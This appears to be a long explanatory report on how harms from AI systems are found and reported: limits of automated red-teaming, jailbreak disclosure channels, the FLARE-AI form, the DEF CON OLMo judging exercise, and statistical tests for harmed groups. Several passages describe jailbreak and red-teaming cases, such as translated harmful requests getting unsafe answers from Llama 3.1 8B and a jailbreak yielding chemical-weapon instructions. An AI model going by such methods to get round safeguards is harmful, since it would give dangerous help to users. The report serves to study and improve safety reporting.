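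The evidence on variety is less favourable. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *RedTopic* that methods working from a list of harmful topics can't go beyond the list, while methods without one tend to repeat themselves. One kept producing prompts about hackers and another about assassins. Their system starts from ordinary prompts and earns a reward for changing the subject, which produced a wider range of attacks. But it uses an existing safety model to judge whether two topics differ, so it may miss distinctions the safety model never learnt.

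Automated methods inherit the assumptions of whoever wrote the categories, starting examples and rules for judging answers. Wei and colleagues used six categories, including data theft and tool misuse. Their system found new attacks within these categories, but an error such as a chatbot giving tenants the wrong appeal deadline wouldn't have fitted any of them.

Gaikwad argues that a faster search can't reveal that a category is missing. He compares this with cryptography, where academics spent years testing the mathematics of codes while almost all cash machine fraud came from faulty installation and human procedures. Researchers with other backgrounds later showed they could recover a secret key by measuring how long a device took to compute or how much current it drew. According to Gaikwad, decades of progress in automated codebreaking had produced no such attacks.

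He also ran a small test on Llama 3.1 8B, an older model that anyone can download. It gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The 375 requests were machine translations of the 75 English ones, and another AI model judged the answers without a native speaker checking them, so the exact rates mean little. The test fits the earlier results from Yoruba. But because it was automated, it also shows that a computer can find such failures once somebody thinks of trying other languages.

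Translation doesn't capture everything that local people know. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) notes that even professional translators can struggle to imitate real disinformation, because doing so requires understanding psychology and social media as well as the culture. The paper instead generates attacks from fact-checks published in different places. This is a promising way to automate more of the work, but it depends on local fact-checkers having already noticed the false claims.

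Gaikwad's argument is strongest against systems with a fixed list of categories. A capable language model can also suggest new categories, some of them good. It will probably do worse on problems few people have written about, such as how one city's housing office treats tenants who share a phone. For now, it makes sense to leave most of the repetitive searching to machines and have people add categories, supply local examples and check disputed answers.

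Gaikwad says his argument would fail if an automated attacker with an English-centred list found local harms as often as local people did. A developer could test this in one language by giving the automated attacker and local people the same budget and counting the valid findings from each that fit none of the original categories.

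## Setting up a reporting channel for every user

After release, users may find harms that testers missed, but a developer will hear about few of them unless reporting is easy. Dai and colleagues describe the decisions involved in building a channel for aggregated individual reporting, where the aim is to act on patterns across many reports. One of their examples is a hypothetical AI scribe, software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes. A real hospital would have to make the same decisions.

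### The system and the people it affects

The organisers first decide which system people will report on. For the hospital, this could be the scribe as its own clinics use it, or the same product in every hospital that has bought it. Reports from one hospital are easier to investigate, but a fault that affects one patient in 5,000 could take a long time to show up there. If some clinics use a different brand, the form has to record which one so that the hospital doesn't mix up the faults of two products.

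They then decide who may report. Clinicians and patients should both be able to, because they are likely to notice different mistakes. A doctor who reads the draft straight after an appointment may see that it says "no chest pain" when the patient complained of chest pain. If she misses this, the patient may spot it when he reads the notes at home. He is also more likely than the doctor to notice a mistake in his family history. For ChatGPT, Dai and colleagues consider accepting reports from users' friends and relatives. The hospital could do the same for carers, since a patient with dementia may not be able to check the notes.

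### Who runs the channel

The company that makes the scribe, the hospital or an outside body could run the channel.

The company knows when it changed the software, can collect more data about a suspected fault and can fix it. But it can define the problem too narrowly, ignore its findings or keep them to itself.

The hospital can tell clinicians not to use the scribe for certain appointments, correct a patient's record and press the company for a fix. It can't rewrite the software, and it sees only its own patients. It may also be reluctant to publicise mistakes in its own records.

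A regulator or patients' charity could combine reports from many hospitals and put legal or public pressure on the company, but it would know little beyond what the reports contain and couldn't repair anything. Dai and colleagues describe several projects run by outsiders, with mixed results. Fairfare, which collects data on what ride-hailing drivers earn, produced statistics that contributed to new legislation. Mozilla used a browser extension to collect YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study. Another project, UberCheats, no longer exists, and many outside audits depend on grants that may run out.

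For an AI scribe, the hospital is probably the best place to receive reports. Patients already deal with it, and it can protect them without waiting for the company. It should still send the reports to the company and to an outside body, because a fault that looks like chance in one hospital may be obvious when reports from twenty are combined.

### How people find it and what they report

The easiest place to report a problem is where people notice it. For clinicians, this could be a button beside the draft note, and for patients, a link in the message saying their notes are ready. Patients who don't use the hospital's website would need a poster, a leaflet or a phone number. Dai and colleagues also suggest advertising on social media, but point out that how the channel is publicized may affect who reports and why.

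A clinician's report could include the AI scribe's draft and the clinician's edits to it. A patient usually sees only the final note and would describe the mistake in their own words, so the hospital would have to look up the draft to find out whether the scribe or the clinician made it.

The form could also ask about the patient's background, how serious the problem was and what should have happened. Asking about language would help the hospital learn whether the scribe makes more mistakes when patients speak through an interpreter. But every extra question will put some people off reporting. The form should allow for problems that develop over weeks, such as a scribe that gradually drops older diagnoses from a patient's history.

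The organisers can pay for reports that turn out to be right, or publish running summaries of what others have reported. Dai and colleagues cite research in which participants were unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour was harmful, especially when they didn't know how others had experienced it. Summaries could help such people decide to report. But summaries could also lead people to repeat the most prominent reports, and payment could attract false reports.

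### Which patterns lead to action

In the paper's example, the hospital learns from the reports that the scribe repeatedly makes mistakes in appointments about pregnancy complications. It tells the company and gives maternity staff temporary guidance on using the scribe. The hospital could have set up the channel to watch for this particular problem, or kept it open-ended to see what emerged. It also has to decide how strong the evidence must be before it acts, which depends partly on the statistical methods it uses.

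A hospital shouldn't always wait for a pattern of reports before acting. If one person reports that the scribe recorded ten times the correct dose of a drug, somebody has to correct the record that day. The scheme Dai and colleagues describe acts on patterns, so the hospital would need a separate rule for urgent individual reports.

The opposite mistake is to handle each report separately and never analyse them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which takes complaints about banks and lenders, passes each complaint to the company and requires a response. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing the database as a whole. The hospital could correct a patient's notes and also count the mistake when looking for patterns across reports.

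Dai and colleagues also make a democratic argument for reporting. Most attempts to give the public a say in AI happen during development, but people who consent to being governed must be able to withdraw that consent later. They borrow a scale on which reports have no effect at level 0, may change the system at level 1, and lead to a default response at level 2. A hospital would reach level 2 if it promised in advance to suspend the scribe in any clinic where serious mistakes passed a set limit. The comparison with democracy is imperfect, because patients who report are self-selected and may not represent the others. But such a promise would still give patients more influence than a suggestion box does.

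### What outside researchers need

Unlike a patient who reports a mistake in his own notes, a security researcher may spend weeks looking for a way past a chatbot's safeguards, then find that it works on four companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors, proposes a reporting system for cases like the researcher's. Two of its authors, Longpre and Appel, summarise it in a post called *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

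Their standard flaw report identifies the system and gives the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. Tags help the recipient decide what to fix first. If the flaw is in the model's answers, the researcher should also say how often relevant prompts produce bad answers.

Researchers also need legal protection, because many companies' terms of service prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection. The paper asks companies to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the company's rules for testing. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) explains that the proposal would also protect researchers from punitive account bans. In return, researchers would protect people's privacy, avoid harming real users and give the company a chance to fix a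 flaw before they publish it. The promise will protect few researchers if the company's rules allow only a few kinds of test.

*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* also calls for companies to pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security holes. It proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass each report to every company affected, since researchers otherwise have to contact each company themselves. The centre would set a period of secrecy so that companies could fix dangerous flaws before the public learnt of them. Longpre, who co-wrote the paper, said in a talk that people who find a flaw tend to keep quiet, email one company or post about it on social media.

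### FLARE-AI

Some of the same researchers have since built a tool based on these ideas. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing and proposed forms for reporting AI problems, which had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Most had a field for the model's name but not for other details developers need, such as the version and whether the person used it through a website or another company's product.

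FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The third question is needed because merely possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. If the answer is yes, the tool refers the person to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. The answers to the other two determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, covering basics such as the system, the kind of flaw and a description, and people can fill in up to 30 to give more detail.

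The person can download the finished report without sending it to anyone, and the tool doesn't store it by default. If the person wants to send it, the tool suggests recipients based on their answers, including developers, incident databases and government agencies. One is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the centre's experts review the reports and, where warranted, arrange for the affected companies to disclose the flaw.

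When the tool launched in July 2026, most of this delivery system was unfinished. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) called the tool a demo that sent reports to only a few organisations. They estimate that informing a dozen organisations separately could take a researcher a day or more, so the finished tool could save a lot of work. But neither the post nor the paper reports how many people have used it, and the paper leaves the tool's effect on reporting rates to future research. The evidence so far comes from trial sessions in which security researchers reported flaws they had already found and pointed out confusing terms and missing options.

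### A form that ordinary users can manage

FLARE-AI is open to anyone. Its designers consulted 49 people from AI companies, universities, security organisations and similar bodies, but they don't list ordinary users as one of the groups. Some of the academics couldn't tell whether the form was for everyday users or experts. In response, the designers made the labels plainer, added definitions that appear on demand and let people answer "unknown" to technical questions.

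These changes help, but a patient who finds a mistake in his notes would still struggle to report it. He probably doesn't know which model the scribe uses, whether the company has updated it or which policy the mistake violates. He can't reproduce the mistake, because that would mean repeating the appointment. His part of the form should include only questions he can answer, such as which appointment it was, what is wrong in the notes and whether anyone has acted on the mistake. The hospital's software can add the model version and the original draft automatically.

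Patients also need different protection than researchers do. A researcher worries about being sued or losing an account, while a patient may worry about who will read about his illness or whether complaining will harm his relationship with his doctor.

The standards of evidence should also differ. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to four companies can reasonably be expected to show that it works. If the hospital demanded the same from patients, it would lose many of the reports it needs to find a pattern. It can accept weaker individual reports because it will check them against its own records and against each other.

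### Routes open in December 2026

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the developers' channels as they stood in August. Both authors have reported flaws to AI companies, so they know the channels well but also have their own frustrations with them. The table combines their account with the FLARE-AI survey and the rules for two public routes.

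| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's content report form | Any user | Content that violates OpenAI's policies or users' expectations | No anonymous reports |
| Feedback button in Google's chatbot | Any user | Offensive, unsafe or harmful responses | No acknowledgement or way to follow up |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks | Researchers the company accepts | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Researchers can't publish without consent |
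| Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks | Anyone | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks | No payment |
| EU AI Office complaint form | Any person or organisation | Suspected breaches of the AI Act by systems the Office supervises | Complainants must identify themselves |
| California's SB 53 portal | Developers and the public | Critical safety incidents | Very high threshold |

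Anthropic's cyber programme comes closest to the 2025 proposals. Researchers don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, can report the same jailbreak to other companies and can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of outside pressure, after the US government reportedly caused access to the model to be suspended over its cyber abilities. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google has argued that jailbreaks need long-term work by several kinds of specialist and are better reported inside the product. But a button for flagging one response doesn't let users explain a method that works on hundreds of questions.

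#### The EU AI Act

FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the right to complain under Article 85 took effect on schedule in August, although an amending law had just postponed other parts of the Act. According to the text Eduverse reproduces, authorities must take complaints into account when they supervise the market, but Article 85 doesn't promise the complainant a decision.

Where to complain depends on who built the system. The AI Office handles systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. This should include ChatGPT, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. The Office also handles AI in very large online platforms and search engines, including Instagram, YouTube and Google Search, according to PPC Land. If a small company built the hospital's scribe on another company's model, the patient would have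 to complain to a national authority. A complaint about how the hospital uses the scribe would also go to a national authority, because the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, leaves most organisations that only use a system under national supervision.

The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* gives each complainant a reference number, and the Commission promises confidentiality, but the tool doesn't accept anonymous complaints. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to a provider. A patient who doesn't want to give his name could ask a patients' group to complain for him, since organisations have the same right to complain as individuals.

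Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but it doesn't give the public a way to report them. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Article 73* gives the deadlines as 15 days in most cases, 10 days after a death, and two days for a widespread breach of the law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company can't report an incident it never hears about, so the rule works better if hospitals and patients have somewhere to report.

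Article 73 has also formally applied since August, but it probably has little effect yet. The rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. The complaint form excludes breaches of that duty, so a member of the public can't use it to complain that a developer failed to report an incident.

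#### California

California's SB 53 lets members of the public use the same confidential portal as developers, but only to report critical safety incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that these include death or injury caused by loss of control of a frontier model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real. A mistake in a patient's notes wouldn't qualify, nor would most bad advice from a chatbot.

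According to the text on CounselStack, the law requires a report to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. Outsiders may find the last item hard to provide, because employees are much more likely than customers to know about internal use.

### Why people don't report

Suppose the scribe makes a harmful mistake in the notes of 1,000 patients. Half the patients notice it, and 40% of those realise that software drafted the notes. A quarter of that group know about the hospital's channel, and a fifth of those think it is worth using. The hospital receives 10 reports, a reporting rate of 1%.

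Suppose that patients who read little English are half as likely as the others to get past each of the four steps. Their reporting rate is then a sixteenth as high. The hospital might receive no reports from them and conclude that the scribe works well for them.

The first problem is that people don't know where to report. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, so ordinary users are unlikely to be better informed. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem, and a person who picks the wrong one may give up. The hospital should take all reports in one place and sort them itself.

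People also can't report an AI system if they don't know they have encountered one. A patient who finds a mistake in notes drafted by an AI scribe will probably blame the doctor. Longpre and Appel point out that companies build general-purpose models into products without the public knowing. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that involve high-risk AI, but they have to ask for it, so it does little for someone who doesn't suspect that AI was involved. A line at the top of the notes saying that software drafted them would help more. The hospital could also accept reports of any mistake in the notes and work out afterwards which ones involve the scribe.

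Privacy is a harder problem, because the most useful evidence is often the most personal. Someone who got dangerous advice about an abusive partner may have to hand over the whole conversation before a developer can see what went wrong. The organisers could let people send an excerpt, remove names or simply describe what happened, and ask for more only if they need it. They could reproduce fewer problems, but they would hear about some that people would otherwise not report. Anonymous reports usually make follow-up questions harder to ask, but the EU's whistleblower tool has a secure inbox where people can answer them without revealing who they are. A hospital or developer could offer the same.

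Finally, people may expect that nobody will answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because a record that they knew about a danger could help someone sue them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence of this, and a small or disorganised safety team could also explain the silence.

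Someone who gets no answer is unlikely to write again. Dai and colleagues suggest publishing the problems found and the changes made, and contacting the people who reported them. The hospital could confirm each report, tell the patient when it has corrected his notes, and later tell everyone who reported the same fault whether the company has fixed it. This takes staff time, so the hospital should budget for it before advertising the channel.

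## Turning reports into findings

When reports about the AI scribe reach the hospital, staff must work out which ones describe the same problem, which are right and how serious each mistake is. Suppose two patients from one clinic say the scribe recorded the wrong dose of a blood thinner, and a doctor complains that it misspells her name. Staff can check the doses against the prescriptions in a few minutes, and should do so before dealing with the spelling.

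If both patients are right, the company may have only one fault to fix, but the hospital has two records to correct, so it should link the two reports and keep both. A patient who writes three times about the same appointment should count once, because later searches for patterns depend on how many different people have reported. The severity grade should reflect the harm a mistake could cause as well as the harm it did cause. If a pharmacist caught one of the wrong doses in time, nobody was hurt, but another wrong dose might still hurt someone.

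Deciding whether a mistake counts as a flaw in the system is harder. All such software makes some mistakes, and the company may reply that one wrong dose in 5,000 notes is within the error rate it advertised. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) raise the same problem in *To Err is AI*, using the example of lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. The invented cases might have been part of a known error rate or might have pointed to a deeper problem that the developer should have disclosed.

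### The 2024 exercise on OLMo

At DEF CON in August 2024, a panel of judges had two days to decide whether each of 200 reports showed a flaw in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. To count as a flaw, the behaviour had to conflict with OLMo's model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. CSET gives the example of a statement that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One toxic answer wouldn't contradict that statement. Four toxic answers to 20 fairly chosen questions would be better evidence against it, because a model with a 95% refusal rate would give four or more less than 2% of the time.

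The judges graded each report on three points, according to AI Village's *Rubric*:

- Significance: does the behaviour violate the model card, so that the developer should change the card or the model?
- Consistency: do published tests already cover this behaviour? If they do, and the report contradicts them, it needs stronger proof.
- Evidence: did the participant choose the prompts in a sound way and try enough of them?

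The 495 participants received $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. McGregor and colleagues don't say how many reports the panel accepted, but AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* mentions more than 20 awards after the first half-day of judging. The top award was $500 by then, so the $7,400 could have covered at most 14 awards of that size. Most of the 200 reports evidently didn't meet the full standard.

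The panel checked each report quickly and fully reviewed only those that passed. It returned most reports at the first stage because the flaws they described weren't significant enough. The most common fault was giving one example of a kind of failure the judges already knew about, without showing that it was systematic. Even with the quick checks, the judges worked nonstop through the weekend, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024).

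The reward rules failed first. Many participants came from computer security, where one working attack is enough to prove a vulnerability, and they were frustrated when the panel rejected theirs. In response, the organisers raised the top award tenfold to $500 and added a $50 award for a single interesting prompt. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so by the end of the first day the panel had excluded jailbreaks from the smaller award. One security engineer objected to this too, but later developed more systematic evidence and earned $2,350 in all. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments, and they recommend keeping small rewards, with limits.

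The panel also had trouble working out what the reports were about. OLMo came with a separate safety filter, WildGuard. While processing reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected the two in an unusually permissive way. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to try again and refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Many reports reflected this arrangement, which participants didn't know about. A report could therefore describe the combined system accurately but be wrong about either component.

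Some disputes were about whether an answer was harmful. The same answer could be dangerous or useful depending on why the user wanted it, and some material was illegal or taboo in one country but acceptable in another. CSET reports that the judges also struggled with answers in Japanese and Korean, and accepted only English from the second day. This made the work manageable, but it excluded failures like those red-teamers have found in Yoruba. A hospital that accepted only English reports would miss those from patients whose appointments may be the hardest for the scribe to follow.

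The panel had lawyers on hand, which proved useful when the winner of the prize for best single report found that OLMo would summarise laws that didn't exist. He first sent eight prompts, and the judges told him the idea was promising but he needed 20. His second attempt led the developer to add a model card warning that OLMo can't replace qualified professionals. McGregor and colleagues expect such warnings to prevent similar harm among responsible users, but they didn't test this, and someone who chats with a product built on OLMo may never see its model card.

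They also suggest that a developer who can't judge reports about some use of a model should consider prohibiting that use. This is reasonable for a specialised use like legal advice, but it would be bad if a developer stopped supporting a language because it had nobody to read the complaints.

The judges' job was easy in some ways. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't show only the failures, and spot checks exposed several reports whose data contradicted their claims. Volunteers helped people improve their reports in person, and McGregor and colleagues think the event would have failed without that help. Most participants were hackers with similar interests, so their reports resembled each other. Ordinary users would report a much wider range of problems and get much less coaching.

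The panel also included the developer's own staff, who had an interest in the outcome. The AI Village planned to have independent experts mediate disputes, and a company running its own channel could do the same.

### Machine-written reports

Anyone can now have an AI model write a long, technical and plausible report in seconds. The small team that maintains curl, a free data-transfer program, received so many worthless AI-written reports in 2025 and early 2026 that it closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. In March it resumed accepting reports through HackerOne, a vulnerability-reporting platform. Project leader Daniel Stenberg writes in daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, but 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the surge in worthless reports.

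Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and neighbouring posts on daniel.haxx.se that by autumn, AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports from recent months, and invented problems had almost disappeared. Ending the bounty may have helped, since people had less reason to send in guesses, but AI models were improving at the same time, so we can't tell how much the money mattered.

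A low confirmation rate doesn't mean that the other reports are junk. In November, curl received 45 reports in one batch from a scanning service run by Anthropic. The maintainers sorted them as follows:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a security problem | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, and the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability | 1 |

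Only 11% of the scanner's reports described vulnerabilities, but 91% identified something to fix. The scanner was good at finding bugs but poor at grading them. Many of the bugs appeared only under combinations of settings so odd that no user had ever run into them. But curl's maintainers couldn't safely ignore the scanner, because two months earlier an Anthropic researcher had used it to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years.

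Accurate reports still take time to check. The maintainers were so overloaded that they refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. Since 26 October they have asked people to post the less serious ones in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg also asks reporters to begin with a few human-written sentences that explain the problem and the damage it could do. He thinks people who can't write those don't understand the problem well enough to report it.

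A hospital could borrow the short summary, but it can't post patients' notes online for strangers to assess. Checking reports is also harder for a hospital. Many reports to curl include a script that triggers the bug, so a maintainer can check them by running it. To check a report about the scribe, someone has to open the patient's record and perhaps ring the doctor. A few hundred invented reports could take up weeks of staff time, so it makes sense to accept reports only about appointments that took place.

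### From single reports to harmed groups

Checking every report carefully won't reveal whether the scribe makes more mistakes with some patients than with others. A woman who spoke through an interpreter and found a mistake in her notes can't tell whether it happened by chance or whether the scribe makes more mistakes with patients who use interpreters. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) describes a test for such differences that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system.

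Suppose the hospital has used the scribe in appointments with 10,000 patients, 2,000 of whom (20%) used an interpreter. It receives 100 reports, 35 of them from this group. The group's share of reports is therefore 1.75 times its share of patients (35% / 20%). Its members may experience more mistakes than other patients, or they may be more likely to report them.

To separate these explanations, the researchers define the report-to-incidence ratio as the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events. This differs slightly from the reporting rate because it includes false reports. If 400 patients had a mistake in their notes and the hospital received 100 reports, the ratio is 0.25 even if some of the reports are wrong.

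The rate of harm in any group equals the share of its members who report, divided by the group's report-to-incidence ratio. In the example, 35 of 2,000 interpreter patients reported (1.75%), compared with 100 of all 10,000 patients (1%). Dividing the group's rate of harm by the average rate gives its relative risk:

relative risk = (1.75% ÷ 1%) ÷ (group's ratio ÷ average ratio)

Interpreter patients are over-represented in the reports by a factor of 1.75. The hospital doesn't know how readily they report mistakes compared with the average patient, but it may be willing to assume an upper limit. If they report at most 1.25 times as readily, their relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, so they suffer mistakes at least 40% more often than average. In general, if a group is over-represented by a factor of at least β and reports at most b times as readily as average, its relative risk is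 at least β/b.

The result depends heavily on b. If interpreter patients might report twice as readily as average, the lower limit falls to 0.875, and the reports no longer show that the group is worse off. The opposite error, missing a harmed group, is probably more common. If the group suffers 1.4 times as many mistakes as average but reports half as readily, it will send in only 14% of the reports, less than its 20% share of patients. The test can therefore identify a harmed group, but it can't show that a group is safe.

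Dai and colleagues also derive a lower limit on how often the harm occurs in a group, (β − f)/(t − f). Here t is how often harmed members report and f is how often unharmed members do, each divided by the average for all users. With β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, at least half the group has suffered the harm. But if the harm is rare, most users have nothing to report, so those who suffer it will probably report far more than twice as often as average. With t = 100, the limit drops to 0.5%. The limit is therefore of little use unless the hospital has good estimates of t and f.

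### Testing after every report

To learn of a problem as soon as possible, the hospital wants to repeat the test after each new report. With an ordinary significance test, each repeat raises the chance of a false alarm, as does watching many groups at once. Dai and colleagues use tests that account for both.

One approach counts the reports from a group and raises the alarm when the count is too high. After t reports, the count must exceed

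tβs + C√(2.07 t ln(k(2 + log₂ t)²/α))

where s is the group's share of users, k is the number of groups and α is the acceptable chance of ever flagging any group wrongly. The first term is the number of reports expected from a group exactly at the threshold, and the second is a safety margin. Setting C to 1/2 makes the guarantee hold for any number of reports. A smaller value, √(βs(1 − βs)), gives faster alarms, but strictly the guarantee then holds only as the number of reports becomes very large.

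Suppose the hospital watches ten groups, accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm and sets β at 1.25. Interpreter patients make up 20% of all patients, so the hospital is testing whether they send more than 25% of reports. With C at 1/2, 47 of the first 100 reports would have to come from them to trigger an alarm.

The other approach is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the group is over-represented. Each report from an interpreter patient multiplies the gambler's money by 1.375, and every other report multiplies it by 0.875. If the group sends in 25% of reports, the gambler breaks even on average, because 0.25 × 1.375 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 1. The chance of ever reaching $100 is then at most 1 in 100, and for ten groups the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. The hospital can therefore flag a group when its gambler reaches $100. If interpreter patients send in 35% of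 reports, their gambler should reach $100 after about 190 reports.

Watching 100 groups would raise the target to $1,000, but the gambler would need only about 280 reports to reach it. Correcting for many groups therefore takes fewer extra reports than one might expect. The bet size is fixed in this example, while the researchers' version adjusts it after each report.

A group can also be defined by something other than demographics, such as everyone who received one batch of a vaccine, or every appointment since the scribe's last update. But the hospital has to know the group's share of all users. It can look up who used an interpreter, while the developer of a public chatbot may not know how many of its users have a disability.

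### The vaccine test

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on reports to VAERS, the US system for reporting possible vaccine side effects. They wanted to see how quickly it would have identified young men as the group at higher risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a COVID-19 vaccine. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and ran the method on the myocarditis reports in the order VAERS received them. The table shows when each test would have raised the alarm in 2021, with an over-representation threshold of 2 and a 10% chance of a false alarm.

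| Test | Men aged 18–29 | Males aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Count with the smaller margin | 34 reports (22 February) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Count with the full margin | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |
| Betting | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |

The younger group was flagged later at least partly because 12- to 15-year-olds couldn't get the vaccine until May. Even with the threshold at 3, all the tests flagged men aged 18–29 within 111 reports, so they were heavily over-represented.

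The real order of the reports helped detection. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the count with the smaller margin flagged some group within the first 100 reports in every shuffle. The betting test did so in about 80 shuffles, and the count with the full margin in only about 20. The researchers had to estimate how many vaccinated people belonged to each group by multiplying the shares for age and sex. This assumes that men and women of each age were equally likely to get vaccinated.

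The researchers also already knew to look for myocarditis, which is a bigger limitation. Doctors had described individual cases in early 2021, and the researchers selected the reports that mentioned the condition. They suggest that a real administrator could have acted on the same case descriptions. The replay therefore shows that the test could have identified who was at risk, but not that it would have picked out myocarditis from all the other complaints in the database.

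Searching every symptom at once might still be feasible. With 1,000 symptoms as well as 29 groups, the betting test's target would rise from 290 to 290,000 times the starting money. Because the money grows by multiplication, reaching that target would take only a little more than twice as many reports about a given symptom. Nobody has tried this on VAERS with the new method, and someone would first have to sort the reports by symptom. Sorting is easier for vaccine reports, because there are standard medical terms, than for reports about a chatbot.

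### The mortgage test

The second test used 2019 applications to three large US mortgage lenders. An investigation by The Markup, a news organisation, had already found racial disparities in that year's loan decisions. Dai and colleagues asked whether reports from rejected applicants could have revealed the problem. They counted applicants as harmed if they were refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and defined 115 groups by race, sex and age.

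No such reporting channel existed, so the researchers simulated one. In one version, applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report a refusal. In another, everyone reported. In the third, applicants with the weakest finances were the most likely to report, so most reports didn't involve the harm in question. The table shows the betting test's average results over 100 random orders.

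| Who reported | Reports before an alarm, threshold 1.2 | Flagged group's true relative risk | Reports before an alarm, threshold 1.8 | Flagged group's true relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants in financial difficulty | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

On average, the first group to set off the alarm had a true rate of harm at least 1.65 times the average, even when many of the reports were misleading. This is better than the method guarantees. In the third version, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average, so over-representation by a factor of 1.8 would guarantee only that its relative risk was at least 0.67.

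The count with the smaller margin was faster but less dependable. When the applicants in difficulty reported most and the threshold was 1.6, it took only 271 reports, but the group it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05. The count with the full margin raised no alarm within 40,000 reports when the threshold was 1.8 and mostly healthy applicants reported. The researchers prefer the betting test as a compromise, and advise starting with a low threshold and raising it if alarms come quickly.

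These results are encouraging, but the simulated applicants were unusually willing to report. Even the least willing reported 10% of the time. If only 1% of rejected applicants reported, it would take about 52,000 rejections to produce the 519 reports in the table's middle row. The simulation also made reporting depend on applicants' finances and not on whether they had heard of the reporting channel or spoke English, so it didn't test what happens when the most harmed group hardly reports.

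The definition of harm also has a weakness. If a group has more people with healthy debts, more of those people will be refused, even if the lender treats everyone alike. An alarm would therefore be a good reason to examine the lender's decisions, but it wouldn't prove discrimination.

### Who reports and who stays silent

The hospital can't tell from the reports alone how readily each group reports problems, and experience elsewhere suggests that the differences can be large enough to matter. Dai and colleagues' later paper on aggregated reporting cites studies of residents' requests to city services, which found that different groups report different kinds of problem at different rates.

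Some of this research, by Zhi Liu and Nikhil Garg, estimates how readily people report problems without knowing how many problems there are. If several people report the same fallen tree, the time between the first report and the later ones indicates how readily people in that area report. This is another reason to keep duplicate reports. The method works because anyone walking past can see the tree. It would work less well for a mistake in a patient's notes, which perhaps two people will ever notice.

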